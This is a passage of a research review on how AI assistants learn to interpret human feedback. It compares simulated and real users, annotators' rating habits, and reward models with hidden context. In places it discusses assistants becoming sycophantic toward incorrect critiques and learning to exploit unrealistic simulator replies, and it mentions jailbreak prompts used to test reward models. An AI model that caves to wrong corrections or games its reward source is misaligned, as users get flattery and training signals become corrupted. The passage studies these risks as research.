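The evidence on the second link, dependence on the training partner, is less clear. Cook and colleagues trained some students with stronger teachers, then tested all the students with the same ordinary teacher, and found that the choice of training teacher made little difference. That is reassuring, but the teachers differed in ability, and all of them explained mistakes to someone who wanted the right answer. Teachers who hinted at mistakes politely, or who commented only on what was good, would have better tested whether signaling style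 matters.

Neither study provides much evidence about the fourth link. Every lesson has the same goal, a correct solution, so a student that misreads a comment gets the problem wrong and has no opportunity to pursue a goal the teacher doesn't have. The teachers are also cooperative, and because they have the solution or the test results, their comments are usually right.

That last feature could cause a different problem. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether training a model to be more responsive to feedback could also encourage sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, but leave the question open. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones. The lessons give some reason for concern. The agent that followed a misleading guide had also trained with a nearly perfect partner. And because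 a lesson ends at the first right answer, the student never practices defending one. Researchers could test for this by having a teacher "correct" answers that were already right, then comparing how often trained and untrained students give in.

### The same assistant with different simulated users

Most requests to an assistant have no answer that a program can check. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied training for open-ended conversation. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same, so any systematic difference between the trained assistants must come from the simulated users.

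The assistant was a small Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights. Its tasks came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. For each conversation, another model summarized what the user had wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. The simulated user saw this summary, but the assistant did not. After up to five exchanges between the simulated user and the assistant, two other models, which also saw the summary, judged the assistant's helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 10. The reward was the average of their scores.

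The set-up resembles an assistance game. The researchers compared four simulated users, all built from the same larger Qwen model:

- a basic role-player, which is a model with instructions to act like a human user
- a role-player whose first message comes from a real conversation
- a role-player with a real first message and a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist
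- a fitted simulator, which starts from a real first message and has had further training to predict what WildChat users wrote next

The basic role-player is the most common kind of simulator in earlier work on training assistants. Its prompt already included instructions to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and avoid too much detail.

After training, Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with each simulator. They also used a second fitted simulator, based on later WildChat conversations, that no assistant had trained with. The table gives the judges' average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

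| Assistant trained with | Tested with basic role-player | Tested with fitted simulator | Tested with second fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator (original assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player, real first message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-player, real first message and persona | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

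Only scores in the same column are comparable, because some simulators are easier to help than others. The four trained assistants score almost equally in the first column, so a developer who tested them only with the basic role-player would have no reason to prefer one to another. When tested with the fitted simulator, the assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 72.9, and the one trained with the fitted simulator scored 82.5.

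Training with the basic role-player improved on the original assistant by 20 points when tested with the same role-player, but by only 12 when tested with the fitted simulator. Training with the fitted simulator improved on the original by about 20 points with the role-player and 22 with the simulator. So the assistant trained on real users' habits also worked well with the role-player, but the gains from training with the role-player only partly carried over to the simulator.

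The fitted simulator and the role-player with a real first message differ only after the assistant's first answer, so comparing them isolates the user's reactions to the assistant's work, where most feedback appears. With the second fitted simulator, which was new to both assistants, the two assistants differed by about eight points. This is some of the best evidence for the second link in language models. The gap also widened in longer conversations with the fitted simulator, but stayed about the same with the role-player.

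### Tests with real users

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list so that they would be familiar with it. At each turn, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and picked one to continue the conversation from. Each conversation lasted at least five turns.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
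|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-player vs. original | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with fitted simulator vs. original | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with fitted simulator vs. trained with basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training with the basic role-player made no detectable difference to participants. Training with the fitted simulator produced a detectable but moderate improvement, since participants still preferred the original assistant in about four out of ten comparisons.

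The judges had awarded the role-player's assistant 12 extra points even when it worked with the fitted simulator. The same judges had supplied the reward in training, so the assistant may have learned what they scored highly as well as what suited its partner. The participants also did only writing tasks, while the simulated conversations covered many kinds of requests. Either way, a good score with an unfamiliar simulator did not guarantee that people would notice an improvement.

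In WildBench, a separate benchmark, the assistant writes the next reply in each of 1,024 real conversations, and a different set of judges checks the reply against a list of requirements. The original assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. This rose to 53.6% after training with the basic role-player, 56.6% with real first messages, 57.7% with personas as well, and 61.5% with the fitted simulator. More realistic role-playing helped, but not as much as training with the simulator fitted to real users. Participants in the writing study never tried the assistants trained with the two improved role-players, so some of the fitted simulator's advantage in that study could have come from its realistic first messages.

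Using a larger model to role-play the user did not help significantly. With a newer model of 32 billion weights in that role, the assistant met 59.2% of the requirements. With a simulator fitted to real messages, the share rose from 60.7% to 64.8% when the simulator grew from 7 to 32 billion weights. Suh and colleagues suspect that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently but not more like a user, while a larger model trained on real messages imitates users more closely.

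### Lower quality and wrong goals

None of this shows that the assistant trained with the role-player pursued the wrong goals. Suppose a user asks it to make a cover letter "sound more like me," and it returns a stiff letter with bullet points. It may have understood the request but lacked the skill to write in a natural voice. Or it may have interpreted "like me" as a request for more polish, because that reading had earned good scores with its training partner. A judge and most users would mark the letter down in either case, but the assistant misread the user only in the second.

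The participants' comments fit both explanations. They often described replies from the assistant trained with the fitted simulator as personal and attentive to context, and replies from the one trained with the role-player as complete but stiff. These comments describe the writing style, and a reader can't easily tell from style what an assistant was trying to do.

The pattern across tasks is more suggestive. On WildBench, the difference between the two assistants was largest in creative writing (12.9 percentage points), role play (11.8) and editing (10.2), and was not significant in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues think this is because open-ended tasks depend on accommodating the user's goals during a conversation. But the pattern could also reflect better prose style, which would help more with creative writing than with mathematics.

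Their data could support a more precise test, since each simulated conversation comes with a summary of what the user wanted. Researchers could show both assistants the same conversation up to an ambiguous reply, ask each what the user wants, and compare the answers with the summary. Adding a sentence to the prompt about how the user gives feedback would then help distinguish a misreading from a lack of ability. WildBench also contains a few requirements that depend on reading feedback correctly. One is that the assistant acknowledge that a user was dissatisfied with all but one of a set of television shows. A score based only on such items would measure interpretation more directly than the overall percentage does.

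The study's assistants were also small by current standards, with three billion weights or fewer. A larger model might depend less on its training partner because it would have learned more about people beforehand, or it might be better at learning a simulator's peculiarities.

### How simulated users differ from people

The third link concerns the difference between the simulated partners used in training and real users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured this difference by giving 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning a purchase. Both groups dealt with the same AI agent, so differences in what they wrote came from the users themselves.

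For each habit, the researchers compared how often it occurred among people (H) and in a simulator (M) with the formula

similarity = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

The similarity is 100 when the rates are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge. For example, 15.3% of people's messages were polite by the researchers' measure, compared with 49.0% of messages from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, so the similarity is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. For short messages, it is only about 7.

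| Habit | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages expressing certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o), 16.5% (CoSER-8B) |
| Order numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

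UserLM-8B and CoSER-8B are models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or characters. The simulators in general gave too much information at once and complained too little. Where a person might write "This is ridiculous," a simulator would often politely suggest trying something else. An assistant that learned from such simulators would get little practice with angry users, and could easily take mild wording to mean that little was wrong.

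Zhou and colleagues combined these habits with the agent's success rate and users' ratings of it into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's models, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

The index compares averages, so it doesn't capture how signaling styles vary between users. A simulator could match the human average of 15.3% polite messages by making every user occasionally polite, whereas among real people, a few might be polite all the time and most others hardly ever. An assistant trained with that simulator would never encounter a consistently polite user.

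These differences affected how often the agent passed the benchmark's automatic check. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people, but more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Simulated users also rate assistants differently. When GPT-5.1 judged the same conversations as the participants, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%. If a developer used those ratings as the reward, training would reward the assistant for conversations that a real user had found robotic.

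The automatic check, which compares the final state of a database with an expected result, also has problems. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. So even when a task has an assigned goal, it can be hard to tell whether an agent achieved what the user wanted.

The participants were playing the role of customers, so real customers with money at stake might complain more. Most were English speakers in the United States, and the researchers identified many of the habits by matching words, which is imprecise. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) used a similar benchmark with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and also concluded that simulated users are an unreliable substitute for real ones.

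A training partner could also mislead an assistant about praise. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify users' reactions in about 239,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a dataset of ChatGPT conversations. It found praise in 1.26% of the messages, criticism in 14.15%, and neither in 84.59%. In the experiment by Loftin and colleagues, by contrast, the largest group of human trainers usually rewarded correct actions and stayed silent after incorrect ones. An assistant that had learned from such trainers to treat a lack of praise as disapproval would misread most ChatGPT users. The neutral messages may still carry information, because, as Naous and colleagues point out, a dissatisfied user may just rephrase the request.

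A large difference between how simulated and real users write doesn't always cause much trouble. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes a robot that asks its user for help in identifying an object. The robot trained with a simulated user whose answers averaged 30.2 words, while a real person's answers averaged 4.3. It still succeeded in 27 of 50 tasks with the person, compared with 29 with the simulator. Most of the small drop came from answers that did not distinguish the right object from similar ones nearby. Only one person took part, but the result is plausible because a short answer such as "the red one" gives the robot less information than a long description without changing what the answer means.

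### Attempts to build better simulators

Suh and colleagues' results support training simulators on real users' messages, but this does not work everywhere. UserLM-8B also learned from WildChat users, yet it scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most of the larger general-purpose models they tested. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates with such simulators to trouble following complicated role-playing instructions. A customer with an order number and a list of conditions also writes differently from someone chatting with ChatGPT, so a simulator trained on one kind of conversation may do poorly in another.

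Better instructions are not a simple solution either. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator about the differences they had found, some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a set of 50 tasks. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found a similar conflict in existing methods, which make simulators follow their assigned task at the expense of behaving naturally, or the reverse. A simulator that forgets part of its task can make a good assistant look bad. The paper's remedy is to train a second model to distinguish real conversations from simulated ones and to keep retraining it as the simulator changes, because asking an ordinary language model to judge naturalness did not reliably lead to realistic behavior.

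The assistant can also affect the simulator. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulated user completed 62.8% of its tasks correctly when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant repeated what it had just tried. The longer replies showed the simulator what it had already requested. When the simulator had its own record of the conversation, the assistant's reply style mattered much less.

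This is a particular concern in training, where the assistant keeps changing. Suh and colleagues fitted their simulator to people's conversations with two older ChatGPT models. As the new assistant develops other habits, it may lead the simulator into conversations unlike any in that data, then learn to exploit the unrealistic replies. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and continuing for only a few turns, or periodically collecting new conversations with people. Short continuations would limit the simulator's errors but would also give the assistant less chance to learn from the later effects of its actions.

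Other recent results support learning simulators from data. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a learned simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. Their average score rose from 26.1 to 29.5, and they improved with each of the nine test users. But the test users were also simulators, and in Suh and colleagues' study a similar gain did not carry over to people.

Naous and colleagues tried to simulate what users think as well as what they write. Before each message, their simulator produces a private evaluation of the assistant's last reply, including a short thought, a reaction and a rating from 1 to 5. For example, it might write privately that the assistant misunderstood the question, rate the reply a 2, and then send only "try something different." A training program can use the private rating as the reward, so an assistant could learn that a user who says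 little may still be unhappy.

However, WildChat does not record what its users were thinking, so Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer their evaluations from the conversations. The simulator learned to reproduce these inferences, which moved the problem of interpreting feedback from the assistant to Gemini. If Gemini mistakes a polite "that's fine" for approval, the simulator will learn that people who write it are satisfied. The assistant will then learn the same mistake from the simulator and be rewarded for it.

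The researchers checked the simulator's ratings against those of real users in 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing. The correlations were between 0.38 and 0.40, depending on the simulator's size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for ordinary role-players. The improvement was statistically significant for the two smaller simulators but not for the largest. Even with a correlation of 0.4, a simulator can still misjudge many individual users.

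Assistants trained on these private ratings also did only slightly better than those trained with an external judge. A very small assistant met 28.8% of the WildBench requirements before this training, 39.8% after training with a role-player and an external judge, and 41.4% after training with the new simulator and its private ratings. Training without an external judge had a clearer benefit in computation, using less than half as much.

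Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, address the variety of users more directly. A model reads a real conversation and writes two descriptions, one of the user's task and one of the user's behavior, including how the user gives feedback. A simulator uses both to recreate the conversation. A judge model compares the result with the original and explains what the descriptions missed, and the first model learns to write better ones.

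After training, the average score for resemblance to the real user rose from 3.41 to 4.95 out of 10, compared with 3.90 for descriptions by GPT-5.5. The descriptions also became more concrete. For example, a user might be described as adding requirements one at a time instead of giving them all at the start, rather than just as "goal-oriented." As a group, the simulated users became more varied and closer to the real population.

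The descriptions seem to capture something about the person, not just the conversation. For 147 people with at least two conversations each, a model had to pick which of four conversations was by the same person as a given one. It was right 44% of the time when it read the full conversations and 51% when it read only the behavior descriptions, compared with 25% for guessing. A description from one conversation also improved the simulation of the same person in another, but only modestly, perhaps because people change their style with the task or because a single conversation reveals too little of it.

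Because the task and the simulated user's behavior are separate, a developer can combine them in any way. For example, one assistant could practice a set of tasks with blunt users while another practices the same tasks with users who hint. If the two assistants then responded differently to a user saying "that's fine" about the same letter, the difference would have to come from how the simulated users had expressed their feedback.

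## How annotators differ in expressing preferences

In the usual form of RLHF, a reward model learns to predict annotators' judgments, and the assistant is then trained to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Two annotators may disagree because they want different things or because they express the same wish differently, and these cases usually look the same in a dataset of ratings.

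### One ranking, two scales

Suppose three annotators rate three versions of a cover letter from 1 to 5.

| Letter | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Warm | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Formal | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A and B rank the letters identically, but B scores each one two points higher. C uses the same part of the scale as A but ranks the letters in reverse order. The differences between raw scores add up to 4 points between A and C and 6 points between A and B, so by this measure A's preferences are closer to C's than to B's.

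Subtracting each person's average fixes this. A and B then have the same scores (1, 0 and −1), and C's are reversed. But the subtraction may remove a real difference of opinion. Perhaps B thinks all three letters are ready to send, while A thinks none of them is. In that case, an assistant should keep working for A and stop for B. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether A is a strict rater or is dissatisfied with the letters.

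### Who gives the ratings

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. The participants wrote their own prompts, many about values or controversial subjects, and received replies from up to four of 21 language models. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect," which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly because it captures how strongly someone prefers one reply over another, but they acknowledge that these scores are less comparable between people than rankings are.

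To rank the models, they counted how often each one beat another in the same person's ratings, so a generous rater had no advantage over a strict one. The ranking still varied with the choice of individuals, topics and groups:

- **Individuals:** random samples of 100 participants often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.
- **Topics:** Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in open-ended ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.
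- **Groups:** compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa.

These are shifts in rank, so we can't convert them into shares of total variation. Some of the regional shifts may also be noise, given how much the ranking changed between random samples. And because people chose their own prompts, participants in two regions may have been judging the models on different subjects. Kirk and colleagues looked for groups who had asked the same thing, such as seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists, and preferences still differed from person to person. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the replies on screen.

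PRISM has one annotator per prompt, which makes it hard to separate a person's taste from the prompt they wrote. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* with a dataset called Community Alignment, in which at least ten people judged the same replies for 2,582 of the prompts. At each turn, annotators picked the best of four replies, and they explained 44% of the comparisons in their own words. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons, about two thirds of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

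By contrast, HH, an older and widely used dataset from Anthropic, contains 169,352 comparisons by only 115 annotators. Each annotator made almost 1,500 comparisons on average, so the habits of a few people could noticeably affect a reward model trained on the dataset.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed nationally representative samples from the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. Participants chose among replies that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as a religious and a secular answer to someone who is grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country. The usual English replies of 21 language models matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

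Annotators can only choose among the replies they are shown. When the researchers sampled four replies from a model in the ordinary way, the set included a reply with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four replies with diverse values raised that figure to 60%. Someone who wanted a religious reply but saw four secular ones might pick the shortest, and the dataset would then record a preference for brevity.

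Recruiting people from more countries does not guarantee that a dataset covers the ways individuals differ. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) removed each rater's average, and each face's average, from a set of face ratings. The largest remaining difference between raters was whether they preferred male or female faces, which their own gender and other reported attributes could not explain. Tastes in faces may not resemble tastes in chatbot replies, but the result shows that people in the same demographic group can differ consistently even after we account for how generously each person rates.

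### Habits in using a scale

Survey researchers call a habit of answering in a certain way, whatever the question, a response style. Some people tend to agree with statements, some favor the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) measures two of these habits from the 36 ratings that each participant gave on a scale from 1 to 5. It uses the participant's average rating as an index of agreeing and the share of 1s and 5s as an index of extreme answering. The analysis then repeats its main test on adjusted ratings,

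z = (rating − the person's average) / (the person's standard deviation)

which gives everyone the same average and the same spread. If group differences in the pattern of ratings remain after this adjustment, generosity and extreme answering cannot fully explain them. However, neither index is purely a measure of style. A participant who loved the music would also have a high average.

Response styles can differ across cultures. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) cites cross-cultural surveys in which East Asian respondents were more likely to give socially desirable answers to keep relations harmonious. This resembles the polite user who writes "that's fine," though a regional average is weak evidence about any one person. Language can matter too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that languages divide up family relationships differently,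 so answers to a question about relatives may not be comparable across languages.

Whether people read or hear a reply can also change how they score it. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new people rated replies from PRISM. On average, those who read the replies gave about the same scores as the original participants, while those who heard them gave scores about 7 points higher out of 100.

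A statistical model can estimate some of these habits if several people rate the same things. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one to summaries of news articles that 15 raters had scored from 1 to 7 for OpenAI. The model predicts the odds that a rater gives a score of k and not k − 1:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

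Here θ is the quality of the summary, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and ρ is the rater's severity. The threshold τₖ reflects how readily this rater moves up from a score of k − 1 to k. If two raters have the same thresholds but one is more severe by 1, the more severe rater's odds of giving k rather than k − 1 are lower by a factor of about 2.7. A rater whose thresholds are far apart will give many scores in the middle.

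Three of the 15 raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also tended to avoid the ends of the scale. After the adjustment, some systems trained on human feedback moved up the ranking. But Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately to each system's summaries, which makes the new ranking tentative.

The adjustment assumes that all raters are judging the same underlying quality. If one rater really wants more from a summary than the others do, the model will treat this as severity and subtract it. Someone therefore has to decide which consistent differences count as style before the statistics can separate style from preference.

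In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) try to avoid assuming that raters share a standard. In their account, a rater first perceives some level of harm in an image, then expresses it on a scale from 0 to 4. They compared crowd raters' scores for AI-generated images with yes-or-no judgments by trained experts. Groups of Latinx and East Asian raters did about as well as others at generally giving unsafe images higher scores than safe ones. But the same groups scored lowest on a second measure, which tests whether images are more likely to be unsafe with each step up the scale.

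We would expect that pattern from people who share the experts' broad view of harm but either use the middle of the scale differently or perceive moderate harms differently. When the researchers replaced the experts' judgments with those of the other crowd raters, groups of Black raters scored lowest on both measures. Which group appears unusual therefore depends on whose judgments are used as the standard.

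Language models have rating habits too, which matters because they often act as judges in training. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine models to rate social media comments with a hate speech questionnaire that thousands of people had already used. The models and the people ranked the comments in nearly the same order (correlation 0.92), but the models had much higher thresholds for rating a comment as dehumanizing or as calling for violence. This resembles the case of annotators A and B, who share a ranking but use the scale differently.

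The models also agreed well with one another about violence, even though the answer options for that question did not work as an ordered scale for them. So agreement among raters is not enough to show that a scale measures what its designers intended.

### When the same person rates twice

A stable preference or style should produce similar answers when someone sees the same thing again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between two replies after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called a reply "much better" and fell to 59% when they had called it "slightly better," so the stronger answers were more reliable.

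Other small checks had similar results. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again in reverse order after a delay. They gave the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated images again after six months. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was moderate, and most changes were to a neighboring score.

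*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that many annotations do not reflect any preference. The researchers searched PRISM for cases where one person rated the same exchange more than once, and found 44 in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35. One annotator saw the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the annotator probably had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases and had made one up on the spot in another 14. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions do not describe annotations in general.

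Random changes of this kind would tend to average out, but Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of a systematic difference in a second dataset, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that treating all annotators alike biases the result toward permissiveness. But the difference may come partly from how people use the scale, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

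Consistency checks can miss differences in how annotators interpret a question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful," which one annotator may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each could rate the same reply the same way every time. Their disagreement would look like a difference in taste, even if both would want the same reply when they had the same problem. Detecting the different interpretations requires other methods, such as asking annotators how they understood the question.

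### A reward model that represents no one

Most reward models receive no information about who made a comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning that it affects the annotators' answers but is missing from the reward model's input. The standard training method fits one score per reply using the Boltzmann formula for choices between two options. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, this method ranks each reply by its average chance of being chosen over the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule known as the Borda count.

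Suppose 60% of annotators prefer plain cover letters and 40% prefer formal ones. Everyone compares pairs of letters and always picks the one they rank higher.

| Letter | Rank in plain group (60%) | Rank in formal group (40%) | Average chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 4 | 60% |
| Warm | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Witty | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| Formal | 4 | 1 | 40% |

The warm letter beats the plain letter 40% of the time, the witty one 100% and the formal one 60%, for an average of 67%. The reward model therefore ranks the letters warm, plain, formal, witty, which matches neither group's ranking. It puts the warm letter first even though 60% of annotators prefer the plain one.

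If these groups want different things, the warm letter may be a sensible compromise, since everyone ranks it second. But the outcome depends on which letters are compared, and an unpopular letter can change which of the others wins. Without the witty letter, the plain one would average 60% and the warm one only 50%, so the plain letter would come first.

Now suppose everyone wants a plain letter for themselves, but 40% of annotators took the instruction to "choose the better letter" to mean the one that would take more skill to write. They might then choose exactly as the formal group did. If so, the data and the reward model would be the same as before, but the warm letter would be a mistake rather than a compromise between two tastes. The developer should then rewrite the instructions instead of looking for a balance between groups.

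Siththaranjan and colleagues found a real case of mixed criteria in the HH dataset, where annotators had judged some pairs of replies by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them with "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
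|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model followed neither criterion as well as the model trained for that criterion. We would expect this when a reward model has to use one scale for two purposes. The annotators were following instructions, so the result does not show that they differed in style.

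As a remedy, the researchers trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that hidden context matters. By one of their measures, the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores when the data concerned only helpfulness, and 53% when it combined the two criteria. Ranking replies cautiously, by the low end of the range, reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13.4% in the best case. The method can reveal that annotators' answers conflict, but it can't distinguish annotators who want different things from annotators who understood the question differently.

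### From annotators to an assistant's interpretation

These studies add to the evidence from human teachers that people signal differently, which is the third of the four links. The HH dataset also shows that a pool of annotators can be very small. But a reward model scores replies, and an assistant can learn from it that people like short letters without learning anything about what "that's fine" means.

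In longer conversations, annotators' habits could still affect how an assistant learns to interpret feedback. In PRISM and Community Alignment, the annotator writes the follow-up messages and judges the replies. Suppose an annotator responds to a draft letter with "okay, and the ending?" and prefers a reply that leaves the rest of the letter unchanged. Training a reward model on that choice gives it some information about what this annotator meant by "okay." If most annotators use the word to express approval, an assistant trained with the reward model may learn to interpret it as approval no matter who says it.

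This route is plausible, but the datasets don't show that an assistant has learned one group's style this way and then misapplied it. The disagreements could equally lead to an assistant that understands everyone's messages but gives bland compromise answers that fail to satisfy people's different wants.

### What pairwise comparisons remove

Most reward models learn from comparisons between two replies, so differences in rating style may hardly matter. Annotators A and B would make the same choice in every comparison of the three letters, although their ratings never match. More generally, any habit that raises or stretches a person's scores without changing their order has no effect when they only choose the better reply. This argument is strong when the differences are in severity or extreme answering.

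But comparisons cannot remove differences in how people understand the question. An annotator who looks for skill will choose differently from one who looks for a letter they would send, however simple the interface is. Comparisons also cannot remove the effect of mistaken beliefs, as the trial with the cookie-fetching character showed.

Some differences in habit also remain when the interface lets people call a tie. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous models at once and choose between them. People aged 18 to 34 declared a tie in 9.7% of comparisons, compared with 12.5% for those aged 55 and over. Older people may be more reluctant to name a winner, or they may see less difference between the models. The effect is small either way. Age groups also disagreed about which models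 were better, and that disagreement is more likely to reflect what they want.

The wording of the question had a much larger effect on ties. Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons of trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when asked to choose an overall winner. A tie about safety may mean that both models were equally safe, or that the participant couldn't judge their safety from the conversation.

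Comparisons derived from ratings can also depend on how each annotator used the rating scale. Kirk and colleagues used a threshold of 5 points for ties when they ranked the models in PRISM. A participant who kept all their scores between 60 and 64 would therefore have had no influence on the ranking, even with a clear favorite.

Finally, comparisons discard the strength of annotators' preferences along with their habits. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions assistant that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are from wealthier families and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points on average, but four out of five comparisons favor leaving it out, so a reward model trained on them will learn to leave it out. The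 researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Ratings could preserve the strength of a preference, but only if everyone uses the scale the same way. A low-income student who never gives more than 3 out of 5 would look almost indifferent, even if their preferences were strong. The developer therefore has to choose between ratings, which mix strength of preference with rating style, and feedback that contains little information about either.

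We can still learn a good deal by comparing one person's ratings with each other. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) does this with PRISM, comparing only the scores a participant gave to different replies to the same prompt. This cancels out differences in how generously people score overall, and it leaves plenty of variation, with a median gap of 52 points between the highest and lowest scores. The method works because each participant saw several replies side by side. When a user gets one draft and writes "that's fine," the assistant can't see what, if anything, the user compared it with.

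## Feedback from users of deployed assistants

Annotators judge replies on request, while most users of an assistant carry on with their work and reveal what they thought of a reply through their next message, a button press or leaving. Training on this feedback should narrow the gap between training partners and users, because it comes from the people the assistant serves, but someone still has to decide what those people meant.

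### What users write

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for unprompted feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read 300 conversations, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223.

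| Kind of feedback | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Correction that says what to fix | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Complaint without a fix | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Thanks or praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

These categories leave out users who notice an error and say nothing. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried to use silence as feedback too. In one version of their method, a chatbot's message counts as good if the user replies at all and as bad if they don't. They call this a coarse proxy. A user might stop replying because their cover letter is finished or because they have given up on it.

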